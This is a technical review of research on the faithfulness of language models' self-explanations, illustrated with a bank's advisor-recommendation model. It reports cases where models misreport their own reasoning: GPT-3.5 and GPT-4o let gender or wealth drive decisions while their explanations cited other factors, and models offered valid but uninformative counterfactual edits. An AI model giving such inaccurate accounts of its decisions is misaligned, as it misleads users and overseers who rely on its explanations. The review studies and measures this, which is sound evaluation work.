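With two labels, these figures are effectively an upper limit on how often a one-word list can pass the test. The label changes when the probability of the original label falls below one half. If blanking the most influential word doesn't bring it that low, blanking any other single word won't either. So for about two-thirds of the tweets, every one-word list would fail the test, even one that names the most influential word.

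One reason is that words can make each other redundant, just as fields in a client's record can. In "I hate waking up early, it's awful", the complaint is still clear with "hate" blanked out, because "awful" also conveys it.

The models' own lists look better against this ceiling, though still not good:

| 1,000 tweets | Word the model listed | Most influential word | Listed word as a share of the ceiling |
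|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.124 | 0.342 | 36% |
| 13B | 0.134 | 0.304 | 44% |

After training, the models' listing scores on a separate set of tweets were 0.300 and 0.255, fairly close to the ceiling. The tweets average 13 words, so choosing a word at random would score about 0.03 if each tweet whose result could change had exactly one word that would change it. The untrained models scored higher than that, so they did better than chance unless many tweets had several such words.

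Hiding more words raises the highest possible rate of label changes, but not to 100%. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in a task with two labels, hiding the whole text changed the label only half the time. One model, Gemma 2B, labeled every fully hidden text negative, so hiding all of a negative review could never change its label. Madsen and colleagues reduced this problem by letting models answer "unknown" and counting an explanation as faithful if the model could no longer classify the text.

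Rewriting and listing have different maximum scores because rewriting can add evidence for the other label. "I love waking up early" is clearly positive, whereas the same tweet with "love" blanked out could be either. Doi and colleagues also built their own rewrites by replacing the most influential word, and these changed the 13B model's label in 43.5% of tweets. The trained model reached 59.5% with its own rewrites, in which it could add, remove or replace any one word, so 43.5% is not the maximum. A higher score for rewriting than for listing is therefore not evidence that models explain themselves more faithfully by rewriting.

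### Why naming more words makes the test easier

In the tweet about hating mornings, blanking "hate" alone may not change the label, but blanking both "hate" and "awful" probably will. A model that lists every word in a tweet is certain to include the ones that mattered, but its list doesn't explain the label. Doi and colleagues point out that a long list can pass the test unfairly, so most of their experiments allow only one word.

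They also lifted the limit and let the models use any number of words on the tweets:

| Model | Listing | Blanking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.120 → 0.216 | 0.102 → 0.074 | 0.173 → 0.246 |
| 7B, trained | 0.300 → 0.451 | 0.271 → 0.154 | 0.241 → 0.231 |
| 13B, untrained | 0.140 → 0.234 | 0.110 → 0.125 | 0.303 → 0.345 |
| 13B, trained | 0.255 → 0.435 | 0.204 → 0.174 | 0.595 → 0.497 |

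Listing scores rose by at least half in every row, but this doesn't mean the longer lists were more faithful. The other two formats had mixed results, perhaps because removing the limit also made many previously invalid answers valid.

Doi and colleagues then compared explanations that used the same number of words, from one to five. Training helped consistently at every length only in the listing format. A tester who wants to allow longer lists could also compare explanations of equal length, or compare each list with the same number of randomly chosen words.

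### Training in one format and testing in another

Madsen and colleagues suggested training a model to explain itself in one format and testing it in the others. If its explanations improved in every format, the model would seem to have gained a general ability to explain itself, rather than just learning to do better on one test. This would also give some reason to trust free-form explanations, which are harder to check.

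Doi and colleagues ran this experiment and found that improvements did carry over. After training on word lists for tweets, for example, the 13B model also produced more faithful blanked and rewritten tweets. But some of these results depend on very few answers, because models trained in one format often broke the rules of another:

| 13B model trained on tweets | Valid lists | Valid blanked tweets | Valid rewrites |
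|---|---|---|---|
| By listing | 4,964 | 175 | 1,069 |
| By blanking | 3,293 | 4,719 | 96 |
| By rewriting | 4,793 | 617 | 4,516 |

Transfer between listing and rewriting is better supported than transfer from blanking to rewriting. On headlines, the model trained on listing followed the rules in only one of its blanked texts.

Training on lists also carried over to other tasks. The 13B model trained on tweets gained 0.072 on sentence implication and 0.044 on headlines. The words it listed changed with the task, from words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets to "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines, so it hadn't just memorised a list of emotional words.

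It is less clear that the models learned about themselves. The researchers chose the training words by blanking words out, and the test uses the same method, so part of the gain comes from training for the test. A model could also improve by learning which words influence sentiment classifiers in general. Training one model on another model's influential words would help separate these explanations. If it improved just as much, it would not have needed to learn anything about itself.

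### Edits that change the decision but explain little

A counterfactual is an input rewritten to show what would change the model's decision. It is valid if the decision changes when the model is given the rewritten input in a fresh session.

Models don't always produce valid counterfactuals, so Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ask for several candidates at a high temperature, which makes the answers vary, and test each one on the model. The model doesn't need to understand itself, because testing filters out the invalid candidates. In their experiments, this method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP. If each candidate independently has a 40% chance of being valid, six attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the chance is only 10%, it takes 29 attempts.

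Validity alone is a low standard. In one of Madsen and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 had to make a negative review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible. It wrote an almost entirely new review that called the film thrilling and a must-see. The label changed, so the explanation counted as faithful, but it didn't show which part of the original review had made it negative.

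Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how much larger such edits are than necessary. They used records with only two to four fields and had each model judge every possible combination of values, so they could look up the smallest change that would have altered any decision. In one task, the model judged whether each of 1,600 houses was worth more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

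They measured the size of a change by dividing the change in each field by that field's full range and averaging over the fields. The excess distance is the part of the change that the model didn't need:

> excess distance = size of the model's edit − size of the smallest edit that works

Suppose a model predicts that a house with 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors is worth less than the threshold, but would change its answer if the house had 4,000 square feet. Floor area ranges from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the smallest edit that changes the answer has a size of (2,000 ÷ 9,500) ÷ 4, or about 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, its edit has a size of 0.67 and an excess distance of 0.62.

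Models often proposed edits that were valid but uninformative. When o3 had to raise a house's value above the threshold, it proposed the largest possible house in 46% of cases. Almost any sensible model would value that house above the threshold, so the edit gives no information specific to o3.

The researchers then asked for the smallest edit that would work and explained how they would measure it. These are some of the results for house prices:

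| Model | Valid, any edit | Excess distance | Valid, smallest edit requested | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.9% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |

The edits became much smaller, but most no longer changed the decision. The excellent distances in the last column cover only valid edits, meaning those that did change it, and a tiny edit is most likely to be valid when the house was already close to the threshold. Across all seven models and three tasks, the first prompt produced a smallest valid edit in 3% of cases and the second in 15%.

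Mayne and colleagues investigated why the edits failed. Unstable decisions did not explain the failures, since 91.4% of Llama's failed edits on a task about people's incomes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic wasn't the main problem either, since o3 always picked the closest of four houses in a separate test. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 70B suggested a possible cause. In 30 samples, it never tried to predict its own answer to the edited record, and it often wrote as if another model would make the decision. But telling it to predict its own answers raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

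These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that larger models more often produced edits that changed their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and how well it found edits that were both valid and small.

Either kind of failure could mislead the bank. Suppose the model says it would have recommended Advisor 3 to a client who was 25, had ten million dollars, owned no business and wanted fast growth. This may be true, but the employee learns only that a completely different client would get a different advisor. If the model falsely says it would have chosen Advisor 3 had the client been 57 instead of 58, she will wrongly believe that the client was just over an age cutoff.

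She can't check every possible record as Mayne and colleagues did, because even with two values each, 18 fields have 262,144 combinations. But she can start from the large edit that works and undo its changes one at a time. If the model still recommends Advisor 3 after she restores the business, she leaves it in and moves on to the next field. She ends with an edit in which every remaining change is necessary, although a different, smaller edit might also have worked.

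## Testing free-text explanations

Designing edits by hand for each of thousands of free-text explanations would take too long, so researchers have automated the work in three ways. They plant a detail in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it, use a second model to find and vary the concepts in the input, or check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions.

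### Planting a detail

Suppose a tester adds to the client's record that she sails at weekends. If the bank's model now recommends Advisor 3, its explanation should mention sailing. If it still recommends Advisor 7, sailing made no difference and the explanation should leave it out. The tester repeats this on many records and calculates the correlation between whether the added detail changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned that detail.

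Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, call this correlation the phi-CCT. It simplifies the Correlational Counterfactual Test from *The Probabilities Also Matter* by not requiring the model's probability for each possible answer, which companies don't always reveal. The simpler score accounted for 92% of the variation in the older one.

In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B read about a man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and judged whether the man was outdoors. The model was almost certain that the text left this open. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model became 94% sure that he was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

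#### A worked table

Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions and 20 of them change the decision. One model writes brief explanations and another writes exhaustive ones.

| | Brief: mentioned | Brief: not mentioned | Exhaustive: mentioned | Exhaustive: not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 insertions that changed the decision | 15 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| 80 insertions that did not | 15 | 65 | 60 | 20 |

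If a and b are the two counts in the first row for one model, and c and d are the two below them, then:

> phi-CCT = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The brief explanations score (15 × 65 − 5 × 15) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 30 × 70), or about 0.49. The exhaustive ones score about 0.20. They mention more of the details that mattered, but also 60 that didn't.

An older measure, the Counterfactual Test, uses only the first row and ranks the models in the opposite order, with scores of 0.75 and 0.95. A model can get a perfect score on it by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model whose mentions are statistically independent of what influenced it can reach 1 on the Counterfactual Test but no more than 0 on the phi-CCT. Subtler tricks might still work on the phi-CCT. For example, the inserted words are always adjectives and adverbs, so a model trained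 on the score could learn to mention only those.

#### Brief and exhaustive explanations

In the table, the brief explanations are more informative. Their hit rate (the share of influential insertions they mention) is 56 points above their false-alarm rate (the share of the others they mention), compared with 20 points for the exhaustive ones. But the phi-CCT can give brief explanations a higher score even when neither style is better. For example, a model that mentions 10 of the 20 influential insertions and 4 of the other 80 has the same 45-point gap as one that mentions 19 and 40, but the first scores 0.52 and the second 0.37. When few insertions matter, a rise in the false-alarm rate lowers the correlation more than an equal fall in the hit rate.

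The score therefore depends on which insertions the tester chooses. If only 1.4% of insertions changed the decision, the brief model in the table would score 0.17 instead of 0.49 with the same hit and false-alarm rates. That percentage is realistic, since 1.4% of random insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer when it had to pick which of two sentences violated common sense. Asking this model for concise explanations raised its phi-CCT, most of all on that task.

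Siegel and colleagues propose a second score, F-AUROC, to remove this dependence. They ask a model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot the hit rate at each level against the false-alarm rate. They add points for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything. They then draw the outer boundary through the points and measure the area under it. The area is 0.5 for a model whose mentions carry no information and 1 for a perfect one. If one model had produced both styles in the table, its F-AUROC would be 0.79, barely above the 0.78 it would get from the brief explanations alone. The two styles with equal gaps would each score 0.725.

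#### Larger models

The study covered 75 models from 13 families and used 20,000 insertions on each of three tasks: the common-sense task above, multiple-choice questions, and judging whether one sentence implies another. In every family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models had more hits for the same number of false alarms, so their higher scores didn't come just from writing longer or shorter explanations.

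This may not be evidence of better self-knowledge. On common-sense problems, a capable model may explain itself correctly only because it makes decisions much as people do and has learned which explanations people find convincing. Siegel and colleagues therefore suggest testing models on tasks with several plausible ways to reach the answer.

#### What a limit of three reasons does

Limiting a model to three reasons acts like telling it to be brief. Suppose the exhaustive model then mentions 12 of the influential details instead of 19, and 4 of the others instead of 60. Its phi-CCT triples to 0.60, although it has no better access to what influenced its decisions and now omits eight details that changed them. Some of those omissions would be understandable, since sailing might decide a close choice between two advisors while three more important considerations fill the list.

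The limit also caps the score if a tester correlates influence with mention across all 18 fields of one client's record. When the model must name exactly three fields, the best possible list scores 1 only if exactly three fields matter. It scores 0.54 if one field matters and 0.63 if six do. Siegel and colleagues varied the length of explanations but not the number of reasons, so we don't know how much a limit changes scores in practice.

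#### Errors in detecting mentions

The test needs a mention detector, a program that checks whether an explanation refers to the inserted detail. Siegel and colleagues' detector searches for the inserted word or another form of it. It misses synonyms, so "her boat" would not count as a mention of sailing. It also counts "her sailing is irrelevant" as citing sailing as a reason. If it missed one mention in five, the brief model's score would fall from 0.49 to 0.42. The researchers tried language models as detectors, but early results suggested that these would make errors too.

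Overdetermination would affect this test even with a perfect detector, just as it affects the necessity score, because a planted reason changes nothing if the record already contains a sufficient reason.

### Varying whole concepts

The bank would rather know whether its model uses a client's sex, which is already in the record, than whether it uses a planted adverb. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests information of this kind. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

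Their method has four steps:

1. An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers. It writes its reasoning before the answer.
4. GPT-4o judges which concepts each explanation presents as influential.

The results give two numbers for each concept. The causal effect is how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes, averaged over the alternative versions:

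> causal effect = average of D(answers to the altered question ‖ answers to the original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across a question's concepts. Because a question may contain only a few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that also uses the results for other questions.

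One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven. The model must say who is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: implied effect | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: implied effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
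| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

The men's wealth affected GPT-4o's answers most, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They always cited the men's tasks, which hardly affected the answers. The model nearly always answered "undetermined" and said that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training makes the model avoid judgements that involve social groups and that its explanations do not reveal this. GPT-3.5 did the same but also showed a bias. It was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was the rich one, and it almost never mentioned wealth.

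So GPT-3.5 has the better score but arguably the more harmful omission. The score can also be high when the concepts have hardly any effect on the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's causal effects on this question were all 0.03, yet its explanations scored 0.45. When the effects are this similar, the score depends on tiny differences and on the results for other questions. A tester should look at the two effects for each concept as well as the correlation.

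These are the scores over 30 questions of each kind, with 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues describe the oldest model as the most faithful, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance. The individual cases are more convincing. In a medical question about a cheerleader with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at practice, Claude's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had a causal effect of only 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32).

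#### Errors in finding and changing concepts

This test depends on the auxiliary model, GPT-4o, to extract concepts. If GPT-4o misses a concept, the test does not vary it. GPT-4o extracts concepts from the content of the question, so it would probably not list the order of the 13 advisors as one.

Changing one of two related concepts can also create an unrealistic case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues applied the method to patient and employee records. It produced a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and an executive on an entry-level salary. A model's response to such cases may reveal little about how it treats realistic ones. Changing one concept at a time also misses rules that depend on a combination, such as the bank's "young and wealthy" rule. The number of answers needed limits the method too. Removing and swapping each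 of the three concepts in the bake-sale question gives seven versions, or 350 answers from each model.

### Predicting the model's other decisions

In the third approach, an observer sees a model's decision on one input and predicts its decision on a similar one, first without the explanation and then with it. The improvement in the observer's accuracy is called the simulatability gain. This approach doesn't require a list of concepts or a search for particular words.

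A gain of ten points means more when predictions were already 80% accurate than when they were 50% accurate, because there was less room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest possible one:

> normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. The normalised gain is 0.0955 ÷ 0.275, or about 35%, so the explanations removed about a third of the errors. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

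The bank could run this test on the prose answer about the printing firm. A colleague would see the client's record and the recommendation of Advisor 7, and predict the recommendation for another business owner who is 45 and wants growth. The colleague would then read the explanation and predict again. The test would work even though "stop working within a few years" matches no single field.

#### Real records instead of invented ones

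Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of inputs from each of seven datasets, six containing records of people and one containing driving dilemmas. Each pair of records consists of two real records that differ in at most two features, which avoids impossible combinations of features and allows two features to change together. Five models served as predictors for each of the 18 models tested. The table shows some of the results, including the share of explanations that the researchers call highly misleading because all five predictors were wrong after reading them.

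| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37% across all 18 models. They rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Siegel and colleagues' finding that larger models explain themselves better may therefore hold only up to a modest level of ability. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved slightly and GPT-5.2 did not.

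The mean normalised gain varied widely by subject. It was 43% on diabetes records and 6% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%. The researchers also tried the test with two models on social-bias questions like the one about the bake sale, and the gains were only 3% and 9%.

"Highly misleading" is a slightly stronger term than the measurement supports. An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong when they see it, even if all five were also wrong without it, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict. The explanations were not more misleading when a person's age changed in the income and breast cancer data, or when sex or race changed in the income data. The risk was highest when the second patient differed in whether she had received radiation therapy. These results suggest that many failures come from difficulty in describing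 complicated medical or economic judgements rather than from hiding bias.

#### How much of the gain is self-knowledge

Mayne and colleagues tested how much any sensible explanation would help a predictor by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
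|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero, but explanations written by another model achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from self-explanations. Most of the benefit therefore comes from content that another capable model could have written, and only two to four percentage points are evidence that a model has information about itself that other models lack.

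Some of the models could have drawn on their hidden reasoning when they explained themselves, but the Gemma models don't reason before answering and still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

#### Errors by the predictor

Without explanations, the predictors expected too much change. When the model under test had given the same answer to both inputs, they wrongly predicted a different answer in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues count this reduction as a benefit. However, an explanation that sounds firm could produce some of it without naming a true reason, because a predictor that expects less change will be right more often.

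Stronger predictors also benefited less. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the three open-weight predictors. After normalising, the gains were still about 23% for the two stronger predictors and 33% to 36% for the others. A study that used today's best models as predictors might report lower scores for the same explanations.

The model under test also adds some noise, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that varies its answers. By repeating the queries, the researchers estimated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would achieve a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so inconsistency explains only a small part of the shortfall. The test can also fail to credit a true explanation. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option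 arbitrarily, which may have been accurate but gave a predictor no useful information.

Changing the role in the prompt had no clear effect on the normalised gain. With Qwen 3 32B on three datasets, the gain was 27.4% for a generic role such as "medical diagnosis assistant", 29.9% for a professional such as a physician, and 26.3% for a specialist such as a cardiologist, with overlapping confidence intervals. The experiment varied only the role, so it doesn't test the effect of length or format.

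### When people make the predictions

The bank's employee is a person, and people may use explanations differently than models do. Separately from their work on passages, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 students and researchers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*). Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without an explanation and then with one.

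| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The normalised gain is about 5%. With roughly 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question, a two-point rise in accuracy could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more, which is a warning against judging explanations by how useful people say they are. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction.

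Models that made the same kind of predictions seemed to benefit far more, but the scoring explains much of the difference. A model could reply that it couldn't guess, which counted as an error, whereas people had to choose. GPT-3.5, for example, used GPT-4's after-the-fact justifications to predict its answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
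|---|---|---|
| Willing to guess | 59.0% | 90.6% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 48.3% | 80.1% |
| Correct, out of those it guessed | 81.8% | 88.4% |

The predictor's overall accuracy rose by 32 points, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by only 7, so the explanations mainly led it to guess more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model predictors matched their answers only about 60% of the time. A good score with model predictors is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help the employee.

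Results also differ on which kind of explanation helps more. Hong and Roth found a large advantage for chain of thought in their work on passages, but in their yes/no study, justifications written after the answer did very slightly better than chain of thought. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were consistently more helpful than the models' reasoning traces. The traces averaged 722 words, more than five times the length of the explanations, which may have made the useful parts hard to find.

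### Training a model to mention what mattered

A test that a computer can score can also be used to train a model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with planted details. The model gets a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions a planted detail that changed its decision, or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with two kinds of insertion. One was a random word, such as "secretly" in a story about someone who stays late at the office. The other was a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They made sure half of the insertions changed the decision, because otherwise a model could have earned most of the reward by never mentioning the insertions.

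| Phi-CCT after training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Hints | 0.664 | 0.607 |

Scores had been near zero before training. If influential and harmless insertions are equally common, and so are the two kinds of error, a score of 0.664 means that the model is right about 83% of the time. The improvement carried over to question sets not used in training, with scores of up to 0.691.

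They also tried a simpler method, which trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned to do this fairly well, but still left the influential details out of their explanations. For hints, the paper prints the same scores for both methods, 0.664 and 0.607, although the scores measure different abilities. One pair is probably a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

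Several things limit what the training achieved:

- **New kinds of insertion.** Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training only on random words, which suggests that it learned a little of the general rule. Training on hints did not help it with random words, and Qwen3 showed no such transfer in either direction.
- **Outdated labels.** The researchers worked out which insertions were influential before training began. A model's decisions can shift during training, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the old decisions or the new ones.
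- **Shorter explanations.** The trained models wrote less, especially when they mentioned no influence. This avoids false alarms but leaves a reader with less context.
- **Rare influences.** If only 1.4% of insertions mattered, a model that was right 83% of the time would still raise many false alarms. About 14 of every 15 details it mentioned would have made no difference.

Hints may also be a poor test for newer models. In a LessWrong post about their study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues write that frontier models now largely ignore hints, and that Anthropic stopped using them to measure faithfulness with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more useful experiment for the bank would reward a model for citing influential facts already in the client's record. That would require many more queries, because the trainer would have to change each fact separately and repeat the measurements as the model's decisions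 shifted.

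## How the wording of the prompt changes the explanation

Most people who use a model can't train it, but they can reword the prompt. They can change its tone or its surface form, for example by using letters instead of numbers or JSON instead of plain text. These changes leave the question the same, so the reasons the model gives should stay the same too. Users can also try to get better reasons by adding worked examples or telling the model to follow a procedure, such as criticising its own first draft.

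### Thirteen requests for three reasons

Pawar and colleagues used 13 prompts. The plainest had numbered items, a neutral tone and flat text. Nine others each differed from it in one way, and three combined several changes.

| Part of the prompt | Versions |
|---|---|
| Ranking marks | Numbers, letters, bullets |
| Tone | Neutral, assertive, Socratic, analytical |
| Layout | Flat text, sections, strict JSON, step by step |
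| Added requirement | None, disclosing the evaluation, fixed feature names |

The researchers report a separate result for only one of these changes, the fixed feature names, so their study doesn't show whether an assertive tone or a lettered list changes a model's reasons. To find out, the bank would have to send the same records with two wordings and repeat one of them, because even with fixed names about 24% of positions changed on an identical query. If the two wordings gave different reasons in 30% of positions, the wording would probably explain only a small part of the difference.

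In the main experiment, the prompt with the "analytical" tone also told the model to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different, and whether that feature alone would determine the outcome. These are the necessity and sufficiency tests in plain words, so a misunderstanding of "influenced" is unlikely to explain the omissions. The monitoring prompt required JSON while the advisor prompt asked for a numbered list, which could account for some of the difference between the two tasks' results.

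### Telling the model how to find its reasons

Pawar and colleagues also tried four procedures for building or checking an explanation:

- **Counterfactual self-simulation:** the model imagines changes to the input and predicts its own decisions.
- **Decompose, then rank:** it breaks the decision into parts before it ranks the features.
- **Self-consistency ensembling:** it combines several attempts at the explanation.
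- **Generate, critique, revise:** it drafts an explanation, criticises the draft and rewrites it.

Pawar and colleagues measured how well the stated order then matched the necessity scores. The procedures' effects varied by model and task, and none consistently improved the match. They call this analysis exploratory and did not test the procedures against sufficiency.

The result is not very surprising, because none of these procedures gives the model new evidence about its own behaviour. Self-simulation helps only if the model can predict its decisions, and Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that telling a model to do this barely improved its edits. A model that criticises its draft can judge whether the reasons sound right, but it can't check what it would decide if the client were 30.

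Ensembling can make a false reason more stable. Suppose education appears as a reason in 70% of the bank model's explanations, although it has no effect on the model's recommendations. Combining five independent explanations and keeping only the reasons that appear in at least three raises that figure to 84%.

### The same decisions explained under three prompts

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues tested worked examples and step-by-step reasoning much more thoroughly. ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether two records, such as one for a Nikon D850 camera and one for a Nikon D750, described the same thing. Seven of the ten datasets were existing collections of products, beers, restaurants and the like. The researchers created the other three in case the models had seen the existing ones in training. One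 of the new datasets, FakER, is a stress test with 105 fields in each record.

The models returned a JSON object with a yes/no verdict, a score for each feature's contribution, and an edited pair of records that would reverse the verdict. The researchers used three prompts:

- **Zero-shot:** the prompt explained what the scores and edits were but gave no examples.
- **Step by step:** the model also had to write out intermediate reasoning.
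- **Worked examples:** the prompt included five matching and five non-matching pairs, each with scores and an edit.

All three prompts let the model decide how to calculate the scores, because the researchers wanted to test the explanations that models give when no method is prescribed, rather than how well models follow one.

#### How much the rankings changed

The researchers ranked the fields by score and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. These are the averages over the ten datasets:

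| Prompts compared | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot and step by step | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Zero-shot and worked examples | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Step by step and worked examples | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.63 means that two prompts put about 82% of pairs of fields in the same order, and a tau of 0.31 means about 66%. Random rankings would agree on 50%. On FakER, no two prompts had a tau above 0.24.

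Some of this disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers repeated the experiments and found that average scores hardly changed, but they don't report how often an individual ranking changed under the same prompt. Two different rankings can also both be faithful, because a model may reach its verdict differently when it reasons step by step.

#### Whether better prompts gave more faithful scores

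To test the scores, the researchers removed the top-scoring 10% of features, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each stage they calculated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its claimed matches that are real with the share of real matches it finds. They then measured the area under the resulting curve. If the feature scores are faithful, removing the top features should quickly lower F1, so a smaller area is better.

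| Average area, whole fields | Zero-shot | Step by step | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Worked examples gave the best average for every model. The evidence for step-by-step prompts is weaker. Teofili and colleagues report that these prompts significantly improved field-level explanations for ChatGPT-5 and Llama, but the averages are slightly worse than with zero-shot prompts. Llama's worse average is due to a single restaurant dataset, where the area was 0.90 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.10 with the zero-shot prompt.

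For Claude, only two of 12 comparisons between prompts were significant, and in both, worked examples did better than zero-shot prompting. With ten datasets, the tests could easily have missed a modest effect. But Claude's rankings changed more between prompts than ChatGPT-5's did, so the wording clearly affected its explanations. The different prompts seem to have produced different explanations of roughly the same quality.

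The edited records also improved a little with worked examples. Claude's field-level edits reversed its verdict 83% of the time, compared with 79% under the zero-shot prompt. The study reports identical field-level results for ChatGPT-5 and Llama on all ten datasets, so one set is probably a copying error.

The gain from worked examples calls for caution because the examples include correct verdicts, which can change how the model decides as well as how it explains. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) found that adding explanations to worked examples often made models more accurate on classification tasks. The prompts were partly robust to explanations taken from other examples. Selecting the examples with the most faithful explanations brought only small average gains, and different measures of faithfulness could disagree substantially about which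 ones to select.

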